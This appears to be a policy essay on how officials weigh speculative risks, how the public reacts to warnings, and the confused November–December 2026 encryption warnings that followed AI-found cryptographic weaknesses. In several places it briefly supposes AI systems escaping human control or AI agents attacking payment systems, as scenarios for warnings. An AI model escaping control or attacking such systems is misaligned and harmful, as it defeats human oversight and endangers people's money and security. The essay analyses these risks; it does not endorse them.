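The cost-loss rule gives strange results when L is very large. If a disaster would cost £100 trillion, spending £2 billion to prevent it makes sense at any probability above 1 in 50,000. But nobody can tell a 1 in 50,000 danger from a 1 in 5 million one. Anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome, such as Kaplan's hostile aliens, could therefore claim the whole budget.

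Part of the answer is that L counts only the loss that the money would avert. If £2 billion would remove a hundredth of the danger, the threshold rises to 1 in 500. Nobody knows of any measure that would work against the aliens. Drastic measures, such as bombing a rival's data centre, also have a small chance of causing a disaster, which an official has to count too.

These replies don't make the rule work at very low probabilities. In an earlier paper on frontier AI, the UK Government said that many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely, but that there was not enough evidence to rule one out. On the British probability yardstick, "highly unlikely" means about 10–20%, which would justify enormous spending. The experts probably meant something far smaller, but readers can't tell from the paper whether they meant 1% or one in a million, and the decision depends on which.

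Leaving the extremes out, as the register does, is safer. If the power station programme passes the test based on a £100 billion loss, the minister doesn't need extinction to justify it. She should be much more suspicious of a measure that passes only when extinction is included. The drawback is that she will do too little if the extreme danger turns out to be real and needs its own defences.

### Numbers that look like knowledge

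A more practical worry is that people forget a number was a guess once someone writes it down. For example, an adviser says "maybe 5%" in a meeting, and a week later the figure is in a spreadsheet next to ransomware losses that insurers have measured.

A minister who refuses to give a number is still making a judgement. If she turns down the £2 billion programme, she is acting as if the chance were below 2%. Her advisers will also find it easier to judge whether the chance is above that threshold than to estimate it. They can honestly say "we don't know, but we think it is above 2%", and then explain why.

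That reply works only if C and L are reasonably well known, and for speculative risks L is often a guess too. The House of Lords Library says that both the likelihood and the impact of loss of control are uncertain. If the loss in the example were £20 billion, the threshold would be 10%, and if it were £400 billion, the threshold would be 0.5%. The minister should ask to see the result for several values of L. If the decision changes within the plausible range, the rule isn't enough to decide the matter.

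Some planners avoid probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives policymakers a set of possible futures to plan for, because how AI will change the world "remains highly uncertain". A department can use them to check whether a policy would work in each one, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends. But this check can't show how much to spend, because without weights a far-fetched scenario counts as much as a likely one.

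### Waiting to learn more

The last objection is that the decision can usually be postponed. Research next year might show whether the danger is real, and £2 billion is a lot to spend before then.

This can split the two advisers who agreed at the start. Suppose a year of research would settle whether the danger is real. If the minister waits, she pays the £2 billion only if the danger is real, but the protection arrives a year later, and a real danger has a 10% chance of striking in that extra year. A real danger would therefore cost her £12 billion on average if she waits (£2 billion for the protection plus a tenth of £100 billion). The adviser who says 5% expects waiting to cost 5% of that, or £600 million, which is much less than the £2 billion cost of starting now, so she would wait. The adviser who says 30% expects waiting to cost £3.6 billion, so he would start now.

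Real research seldom gives such a clear answer, which makes waiting less attractive. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 39% of practitioners were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AI reaches human level, and 39% were sceptical.

In 2015 Mosca suggested a middle course for encryption. He wrote that the urgent task for many organisations was to analyse their weak points and prepare to switch quickly if they had to. The minister could do the same by spending £100 million of the £2 billion on surveying the power stations and designing the new equipment. If that shortens the later work by a year, she can wait for the research and still finish on the original date. With this plan, the adviser who says 5% expects to spend £195 million on average and the one who says 30% expects to spend £670 million, so both prefer it to spending the full £2 billion at once.

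The plan fails if nobody acts on bad news from the research. Survey respondents told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that the US government has no framework for deciding how to respond to warning signs. Before the research starts, the minister would do well to write down which result would release the remaining £1.9 billion and who has the authority to spend it.

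## Whether warnings make people panic

The minister's false-alarm cost, F, covered the trust she would lose by warning of something that didn't happen. Many officials also worry that the warning itself will make people panic. If they are right, she has a reason to prepare quietly even for a danger she thinks is likely. Researchers have studied both worries for decades, mostly by looking at fires, storms and diseases.

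### What counts as panic

Sociologists use "panic" in two main ways, according to Quarantelli's *The Sociology of Panic* (2001). The older sense is extreme and groundless fear. The other is flight in which people drop even their strongest social obligations, as when parents abandon small children to save themselves. The second sense is more useful for judging warnings because an observer can see whether people fled. Whether their fear was groundless depends on how real the danger was, which is often in dispute.

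Newspapers often use the word "panic" for other reactions. A woman who sleeps badly for a week after hearing a warning about AI is anxious. A man who hurries out of a burning building is justifiably afraid. His neighbour who forwards a false report that hackers have emptied the banks is spreading a rumour, perhaps calmly. A fund manager who quickly sells technology shares may be making a considered bet, and a government that bans a product overnight may be making policy in haste. Any of these reactions can do harm, but they need different remedies. For example, a correction may stop the rumour but won't relieve the woman's anxiety.

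Academics add to the confusion by using "panic" in several senses. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, distinguishes five, including panic attacks, outbreaks of unexplained symptoms in schools, and "moral panics", in which people demand protection from a group they think is dangerous. He guesses that 5% or less of the research literature on panic is about flight.

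People also flee only if they have some hope of escape. Quarantelli notes that those who believe they are completely trapped, as in a sunken submarine, do not panic.

### What people do in disasters

In *Panic*, the sociologist Clarke (2002) reviewed about fifty years of research and concluded that people rarely panic, even when terrified. American investigators who studied the bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War found little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. In 1999 an airliner tore open and caught fire at Little Rock, Arkansas, killing 11 of the 145 people aboard. One survivor described smoke from floor to ceiling and passengers leaving in single file without pushing.

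The 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky is a harder case, because 165 people died trying to get out. About 1,200 people were in the most dangerous room, and at first they queued calmly. When the smoke and flames reached them, some screamed, some pushed and some jumped over tables. Clarke doesn't count this as panic, since people didn't attack each other or shove the weak aside. He adds that more people would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner.

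Clarke defines panic narrowly, and someone who was pushed at the exit might disagree with him. His evidence also comes largely from survivors, who may not admit that they trampled anyone. He concedes that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so no statistics show how rare panic is. The best substitute is one man's recollection. Quarantelli, who had spent his career looking for panic, told Clarke that he could recall only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like it in nearly 700 field studies.

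Most of those studies concern dangers that people could see. Two radio broadcasts are closer to warnings, because the audience had only words to judge by. In 1938 an American drama presented an invasion from Mars as news, and a well-known book by Hadley Cantril described listeners fleeing in terror. Quarantelli points out that only 12% of the audience believed the story at all, and that Cantril took his accounts of flight from newspapers instead of his own survey. Decades later a Swedish station broadcast a fictitious report of a nuclear accident. Within an hour, other media were describing widespread panic. Researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the report, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

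It is reassuring that so few people fled, but this was partly because so few believed the broadcasts. Officials want people to believe their warnings, so these results may be less reassuring for them. Even without panic, a warning can overwhelm services. If it reaches 50 million people and 1% of them act on it the same evening, that is 500,000 people, enough to jam a helpline.

### Officials who fear panic

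If panic is rare, officials who keep quiet to prevent it may be causing harm for nothing. This is called "elite panic", a term that the writer Rebecca Solnit, quoted by Schneier (2013) in *Elite Panic*, credits to Clarke and his colleague Caron Chess. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, describe how people in power may fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves.

Clarke gives examples of the first. During the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the power company's representatives did not tell the public, or even some government officials, how serious things were, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". The US Army promised that none of the chemical weapons it was destroying could leak. When some did, it said that nobody nearby had been in danger. University of Arizona researchers found that many people didn't trust the Army's promises, and Clarke worries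 that they won't believe it in a real emergency either.

The most serious accusation is about the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. A note added to *Fear of Fear* (2003), an essay on crisis communication, claims that officials and experts who knew a wave might be coming decided against a warning because they feared panic. Fear of panic can't be the whole explanation, because the region had no tsunami warning system at the time, and even a determined official would have struggled to warn people on the beaches.

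Clarke and Chess rightly call their own argument "evocative, not definitive". Writers on elite panic choose cases in which silence did damage, and leave out those in which an official withheld a doubtful report that turned out to be wrong. The third possibility, that officials themselves panic, is also easy to allege afterwards. A critic could blame panic for the order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, but officials with good secret evidence might have done the same. Still, the cases show that secrecy can do harm, so a minister can't treat silence as the safe choice.

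### When sensible acts add up to harm

Bank runs and hoarding are harder to dismiss. Quarantelli leaves financial panics to economists, so his finding that panic is rare doesn't cover them. Aguirre mentions crowds outside banks only in passing, as a case of mass hysteria that leads to flight, but depositors can start a run without being hysterical or even mistaken.

A bank might owe its depositors £100 million, hold £10 million in cash and have lent out the other £90 million. If it had to sell those loans in a hurry, it would get only 70% of their value, or £63 million. Everyone's money is safe as long as most depositors stay at home. If they all want it back at once, the bank can raise only £73 million, so the first 73% are paid in full and the rest get nothing. A depositor who thinks others are about to run should therefore run too, even if she knows the original rumour was false. Depositors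 who are each acting sensibly can in this way destroy a sound bank.

Hoarding works in a similar way. Suppose a town has 10,000 households and its shops keep 3,000 spare packs of bottled water. If 40% of households try to buy one extra pack, the shelves will be empty, even though one extra pack is a reasonable precaution. The empty shelves then give the other 60% a reason to worry.

In both examples, people respond to what they expect other people to do. An official can't prevent this by telling them to stay calm, and may even make it worse, since a depositor who hears the appeal will wonder whether others are panicking. Deposit insurance works better because depositors who know they will get their money back even if the bank fails have no reason to rush to withdraw it.

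Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers would fail at midnight on 31 December. Alan Greenspan, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, worried that people would rush to withdraw their money. Clarke lists him among the officials who perpetuate the myth of panic. That seems unfair, because people could have rushed to the banks without any of the wild behaviour Clarke describes. The rush never came, though banks had spent months preparing for the date.

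The danger of a run depends on what the warning is about. A warning that AI agents are attacking payment systems this week gives people a reason to withdraw their money before others do, while a warning that AI may escape human control some time in the 2030s does not. Rumours about encryption, like those of late 2026, also give people a reason to rush, because encryption protects most people's money.

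### How people respond to a frightening message

Health researchers call a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a danger a fear appeal. Their most widely used account of how such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* and *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* both build on it. In the model, a person goes through up to three steps:

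1. She judges the danger. How bad would it be, and could it happen to her? If the answer to either question is reassuring, she stops paying attention.
2. If she is worried, she judges the remedy. Would the recommended action work (response efficacy), and could she carry it out (self-efficacy)?
3. If both answers are yes, she deals with the danger by doing what the message recommends. If not, she deals with her fear instead, by defending herself against the message.

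A pensioner hears, for example, that criminals can use AI to imitate a grandchild's voice on the phone. She has a grandson and could lose her savings, so she is worried. The warning advises families to agree on a password. If she thinks this would work and that she would remember to ask for it, she calls her grandson that evening. If she thinks the criminals would get around it, she is still afraid and has to find some way to cope with her fear.

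According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach found in 1953 that people who feel that fear avoid thinking about the topic, turn on the person warning them, or forget the message and play down the threat. The pensioner might decide that the story is hype from companies with something to sell.

A frightened person with no remedy is more likely to switch off the radio than to panic. For an official, the main risk of a frightening message may therefore be that people ignore it.

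### What the experiments on fear found

The largest test of these ideas at the time was *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction they recommended. This means the average person who saw one ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

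Messages that included an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43 across 92 samples, which implies about 0.2 for the others. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even without such a statement. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of efficacy separately, using 158 comparisons and 19,736 participants. Fear appeals worked better when they said that the recommended action was effective. Telling people that they were able to do it made no difference. That conflicts with Witte's model, which requires both. It also seems inconsistent with an earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise. There, raising only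 people's belief in the remedy had an effect of 0.38 (eight studies), while raising their belief in both the remedy and their own ability to carry it out had an effect of 0.98 (seven studies). The two findings could both be right if telling people they can do something often fails to convince them, but being convinced makes a large difference.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding fear to the message did not change how many people had a tetanus jab. Researchers have argued for decades about whether fear appeals work, as *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes, and critics still say they succeed only in rare cases.

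Most of this research concerns personal health choices such as smoking, sunbathing, condoms and breast examinations. This is partly because Tannenbaum and colleagues searched a psychology database and a medical one, and three of the four professional bodies they asked for unpublished work were devoted to health or health behaviour. Health also suits these experiments, which need a danger that threatens the individual and an action that the individual can take. The participants were also unusual, with an average age of about 23 and two-thirds of them female.

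Some evidence comes from computer security. In *When information security depends on font size*, prominent, strongly worded warnings produced slightly more fear and a slightly stronger intention to act than faint, mild ones, but they didn't make people feel significantly more vulnerable.

None of these experiments was designed to measure panic. A positive result means that people moved towards what the message recommended. It would not show whether some of them also panicked, for example by emptying their bank accounts.

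### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

An honest warning about AI has to admit how much is unknown, and officials may fear that admitting this will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read about tigers in India or global warming in the same three formats.

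*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with Covid statistics in 12 countries, then in Britain with current deaths and a forecast for the following week. The table shows how much trust changed on seven-point scales, compared with a message that gave only the number.

| Experiment | Wording | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
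|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment of 2020, 1,122 people | Numerical range | −0.21 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| | Verbal statement | −1.01 | −0.36 |
| 12 countries, 10,519 people | Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| | Verbal statement | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| Britain, current and forecast deaths, 2,309 people | Numerical range | +0.11 (not significant) | No significant effect |
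| | Verbal statement | −0.36 | No significant effect |

Giving a range for an uncertain figure reduces trust little or not at all. Saying only that the figure could be higher or lower reduces trust more, mostly in the figure itself. That reaction may be reasonable, because such a vague statement doesn't show whether the figure could be off by a thousand people or a million, and a range does.

van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article. Giving the unemployment rate as 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", made the figure seem less certain but didn't reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. In another experiment, on migration, people's political views affected how much they trusted the figure but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

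Adding a single hedging word, such as "estimated" or "around", had almost no effect on how certain participants thought a number was. Many AI warnings rely on "could" or "may" to express doubt. If readers overlook those words too, they may think an official is more certain than she is.

But Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people shown a forecast of Covid deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people shown a single number. Neither team tested terms such as "likely" or "realistic possibility", so their results on verbal statements aren't evidence against the probability yardstick.

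### What false alarms do to trust

The evidence on false alarms comes mainly from weather forecasting, because forecasters issue many warnings and everyone soon learns whether they were right. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal, which suggests that residents there had learned to ignore warnings.

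The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996. They found that an evacuation that proved unnecessary had little influence on whether people left for the next storm.

Both findings may be right. Most American tornado warnings are false alarms, so people in some counties have heard dozens of them. Hurricane evacuation orders are rarer, and residents can watch on television as the storm turns away, so the order looks prudent in hindsight.

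In a 2015 laboratory experiment, the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. People followed the advice less when it produced many false alarms, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference. Telling people the probability of frost helped more. Someone told that there is a 30% chance of frost has less reason to feel misled if none comes.

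AI warnings are harder to judge right or wrong than tornado warnings, which expire within the hour. A warning that AI systems could escape control has no expiry date, so people who believe it never have to concede that it was false, while sceptics can call it false at any time. An official who gives a date risks a clear false alarm. One who doesn't may still get a reputation for false alarms, with no way to show that it is undeserved.

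### How far this carries over to AI

The finding that people rarely flee probably also applies to loss of control, because the danger is remote and there is nowhere obvious to go. Mawson (2005) argues that even people who do flee are often heading towards familiar people and places, and someone worried about AI in the 2030s is usually already somewhere familiar. Jacob Coxon's post about extinction reached a huge audience, and the known reaction was an argument among officials and commentators.

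Disaster research is less helpful about slower effects. Sociologists who study floods ask people about hours or days, so they learn little about how years of dread might affect a teenager. Averages also don't show how rare individuals react, such as the man who attacked Sam Altman's house. An experiment with 1,000 people could find a mild average effect and still miss a reaction that occurs in one person in ten million.

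The fear-appeal results apply to some AI dangers much better than to others. People can protect themselves against cloned voices and stolen passwords, much as they can against sunburn. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals work better for one-time actions than for repeated ones, so a warning may do more to make people turn on a login code than to keep them alert for years. But an ordinary person can't stop an AI company from losing control of its agents. Fear appeals, by the usual definition, recommend some action, so the finding that they don't backfire doesn't cover a warning that recommends none. Witte's model suggests that people would respond to such a warning by tuning out or attacking the speaker. It is unclear whether "the government is testing these systems" would work as efficacy information, since the listener has to trust somebody else to act.

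The experiments on uncertainty apply least to AI warnings. A forecast of next week's deaths comes from a model whose record anyone can check. National security practitioners' estimates of the risk of losing control of AI vary widely because the practitioners disagree, and they have no measurements to base their estimates on. Kerr and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about the quality of the evidence for it. They tested only the first kind, but AI warnings involve a great deal of the second.

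There is less evidence about AI itself. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made people only slightly more worried about what AI could do. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did, but thought the scenarios less likely to happen. Warnings about AI therefore reach people who are already uneasy. They may need more persuading that the danger will arrive than that it would be bad. The survey predates the summer of 2026, however, and the attack on Hugging Face may have changed both groups' views.

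Ratings can't show what people would do with their money. An experiment could test this more directly by giving participants a small real sum in a pretend bank, telling them that AI agents were attacking it, and showing them how many others had withdrawn. Half would also learn that their deposits were insured. If only the uninsured group withdrew, officials would have evidence that the fear of a run was justified and that insurance could prevent one.

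## The encryption warnings of November and December 2026

A rough, unplanned version of that test took place in late 2026. At the end of November, a rumour spread that an AI company had broken the encryption that protects bank accounts. On 2 December, American security agencies issued a real warning about encryption but kept its most important details secret. The paper behind the rumour was unrelated to the discoveries behind the warning, but many people thought they were part of the same story.

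### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A related technique, the digital signature, lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. A bank's website needs both. The signature shows a customer that she has reached the bank's real site and not a thief's copy, and the encryption hides her password as it travels to the bank.

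Much of this depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. A computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the result. RSA, one of the two main systems on the web, relies on that difficulty, typically with products more than 600 digits long. The other, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers trust the two systems because decades of attacks have failed, so a new method of attack could weaken them even on existing computers.

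Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could solve both problems, so post-quantum cryptography relies on different ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in so many dimensions.

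### Why spies keep messages they cannot read

Security officials use the term "harvest now, decrypt later" for storing intercepted messages until someone can read them. They were warning about it well before the AI discoveries, for example in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). The agency's December 2026 advisory says that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information".

Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives the example of a bank that sends new customers' passport images and face scans to a company that checks identities. If an attacker copies that traffic and decrypts it years later, the customers can't change their faces the way they could change a password. Adopting better encryption in the meantime wouldn't protect the copies the attacker already has.

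Signatures are different because an attacker can't forge one until he can break the system. That may be why President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set a 2030 deadline for moving the most important systems to post-quantum keys and a 2031 deadline for moving them to post-quantum signatures. The order gave agencies until 2035 to finish everything else.

In Mosca's inequality, a mathematical shortcut would reduce the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. Outsiders can adjust their plans as they watch engineers build bigger quantum computers. They would get no such warning of a shortcut that runs on ordinary computers, and a thief could copy it from the company that found it.

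### From a Slack message to a rumour about RSA

On 15 November, the night before a cryptography workshop at MIT, an Anthropic employee who had declined an invitation posted a 283-page paper in the group's Slack channel. According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*, the employee apologised in a casual message for not coming and asked the group to share the paper only with close collaborators. The participants dropped their plans and read it overnight. The paper's title began with "Galactic", a mathematicians' joke about methods that outperform others only on problems too large to arise in practice.

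On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies almost certainly had major unpublished results in cryptography, some of which would break systems in use. By 27 November he had also written that a theoretical breakthrough was coming that would not endanger deployed systems. *Nature* ran a speculative story on 26 November, and Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement. The blogger thezvi thinks much of the early alarm came from misreading Aaronson.

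The workshop's participants expected questions, so they had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) and put up a website where they promised a statement. On Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted the group's name and a link on X without explanation. Readers took this as a hint. About seven hours later, he added that he was only sharing the link. The same day, Elon Musk, who had nearly 240 million followers, replied to a post claiming that an AI company had "cracked" RSA. He said he had heard this "from a few people".

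Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency founder who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a code computed from a text, and posting one lets someone prove later that he knew the text without revealing it at the time. But anyone who guesses the text can check the guess against the hash, and by 7:10 the next morning somebody had worked out the title.

### What Anthropic published on 30 November

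Anthropic released four papers that evening and said they had no practical consequences for today's security. The papers did not concern RSA. The main one describes a way for a quantum computer to solve some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the method has an advantage only when the problems are enormous.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the old attack takes 2 to the power n/2 steps, where n measures the size of the problem, and the new one takes 2 to the power 10 × (log₂ n)². If n is 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2⁶⁴⁰, so the new one is far slower. If n is 4,096, the old attack takes 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁴⁴⁰, so the new one is much faster, though nobody could run either. The real standards keep n at 256 and add components to gain strength, so they never reach the sizes where the new attack is faster.

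The outside cryptographers published their conclusions the same evening in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the smallest versions of the standards. They advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort.

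Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called the release a "nothingburger", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). That fairly describes the immediate danger, but the cryptographers expected the attack to improve soon and did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems. Anthropic said it now had less long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use. In July, the developers of HAWK, an experimental signature scheme, had withdrawn it from NIST's standardisation process one day after Anthropic published an improved attack on it.

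### Two official statements on one day

By early afternoon on Wednesday 2 December, the NSA had issued its advisory and a separate joint statement with CISA, which protects civilian networks, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Both documents said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use.

| | NSA advisory | Joint statement |
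|---|---|---|
| Audience | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, such as classified networks and weapons | Industry and the American public |
| Description of the danger | "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
| What it covers | The discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" | Recent AI advances |
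| Request | "Immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption | Work together to upgrade "expeditiously" |

Both descriptions could be true, because "significant" describes how serious a danger is, while "immediate and widespread" describes how soon it arrives and how many systems it reaches. The two audiences also need to keep secrets for different lengths of time. A shopper's card number will have expired by 2035, but a submarine's design may have to stay secret for 30 years, so a spy who copies the encrypted design today could still do harm by reading it if an attack becomes possible in 2035.

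The joint statement's reassurance that the danger was not "immediate and widespread" is weaker than it sounds. It would be true of an immediate danger to a few systems, or of one that would reach everybody in five years. ONCD, NSA, and CISA didn't say which of these they meant, or whether they meant that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. They named no algorithm and gave no date or likelihood.

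For the same reason, reporters could not reconcile the two texts. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice research. An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to the Hindustan Times version of the story, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Readers had to rely on that official's account for three days.

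The lattice papers are about post-quantum encryption, not the older encryption that the undisclosed discoveries concern. A company director who confused the two might conclude that AI had defeated post-quantum encryption and postpone the switch to it, leaving her company with the older systems that the agencies were worried about.

### The industry and NIST respond

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a statement that day supporting the government's push. Biometric Update also lists Meta as a signatory, and Cybernews' *No longer a drill* lists SpaceX, so others may have joined later. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, was much blunter on X. He said companies had received a briefing, that it was "a big deal", and that he couldn't give all the details. He advised people to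 assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected.

Prince also wrote "we're not doomed" and later told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, treats this as a retreat from Prince's first posts and adds that the guidelines "are not very clear".

NIST (2026) said nothing until 5:33 pm on 3 December, about 29 hours after the agencies' texts came out. It reaffirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards, told organisations to speed up the switch, and promised to retire the old encryption earlier, without giving a date. In expressing that confidence, it referred to the research that Anthropic had reported, presumably the lattice work. NIST is the one civilian body whose job is to say which encryption people should trust, and it did not explain the private disclosures.

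### The undisclosed discoveries

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed what the unnamed official had said, announcing that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". This assurance is firmer than the agencies' because it doesn't depend on the word "widespread", although "the public" may not include governments and the spies who target them.

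The two companies did not say which encryption they meant. The main public clue is the guidance in which the NSA tells operators of national security systems to find and remove several methods not approved for those systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the list that the discovery may be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier then reported that a source he considers reliable had told him P-256, the most common of these curves, was broken. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256.

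These clues support the same conclusion, but they may not be independent, since Schneier's source or the browser makers could have read the same guidance as Valsorda. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen the lattice paper early, wrote that the claim was still a hypothesis that nobody could check from public evidence. Prince's advice about RSA has less support. The guidance suggests a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet, and the NSA would be unlikely to recommend that if the weakness affected RSA at every size.

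Even if Schneier's source is right that the encryption is "broken", the attack may not be practical. Cryptographers call a system broken when an attack takes less work than the system was designed to require, even if nobody can carry it out. P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to defeat. An attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 268 million times faster, and specialists would call it a break, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows whether the real attack is anything like this. If it is, a cryptographer could say "broken" and an official could say "no immediate threat", and both would be telling the truth.

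### Who was to blame for the confusion

Many security experts blamed the companies for failing to correct the rumours. James Lyne, who heads the training and research company SANS Institute, told CNN that he wished the companies had been quicker to rebut claims about "the death of encryption". Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to say that cryptocurrencies were safe. The mathematician Elliot Glazer said that a result with no practical danger should never have been kept secret.

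Glazer's complaint underrates how long such results take to check. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, two researchers had needed nearly a month to gain confidence in a separate attack that Claude developed in about a week, so fifteen days isn't slow for a 283-page paper. But checking the paper didn't require silence about the rumour. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a member of the review group, also said that Anthropic kept changing the release date and was "kind of lackadaisical about it".

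A denial would have been harder to write than the critics suggest. If Anthropic had found the other weaknesses by 29 November, it couldn't honestly have said that its models had found nothing wrong with the encryption in use. It could have said that the forthcoming paper didn't affect any system in use, which was true and would probably have calmed many people. But an attentive reader would have asked about Anthropic's other work, and a refusal to answer would have started a new rumour. Because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic faced this problem.

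Knodel (2026) offers the opposite diagnosis in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wishing that everyone had "waited patiently for the disclosure instead of engaging in breathless commentary". She notes that cryptographers plan for algorithms to fail, and finds it ironic that people took a group formed to give calm advice as evidence of catastrophe. Her advice suits the lattice paper, which came out within days of the rumour and was harmless for now, better than the undisclosed discoveries, which nobody has promised to publish. Some people also have to act before a disclosure, such as a bank's head of security whose board wants an answer by Monday.

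Her article, from 3 December, also concluded that "we are largely fine". That was a reasonable reading of the lattice results, but it appeared two days before the companies confirmed that they had found real weaknesses elsewhere. Others had drawn the same conclusion after 30 November, taking a harmless paper as proof that the scare was baseless. The people who spread the rumour were wrong about RSA and the paper, but they were right that AI companies knew something troubling about encryption in everyday use.

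Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that officials withheld too much. He complains that NIST named no algorithms, that its statement was hard to find, and that the experts who knew more had apparently promised to keep quiet. The public therefore had to work from "breadcrumbs", and many of the most useful ones came from the NSA, which much of the field distrusts.

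There is a good reason for the secrecy, since a hostile government that learns which system has a weakness can tell its own mathematicians and AI models where to look. That reason is weaker once officials have published a list from which an expert can make a plausible guess the same evening. A capable adversary can draw the same conclusion from the list as Valsorda did, while an ordinary company does not know whether to believe him. If his guess is wrong, secrecy still hides the real weakness, but companies may be hurrying to replace the wrong system.

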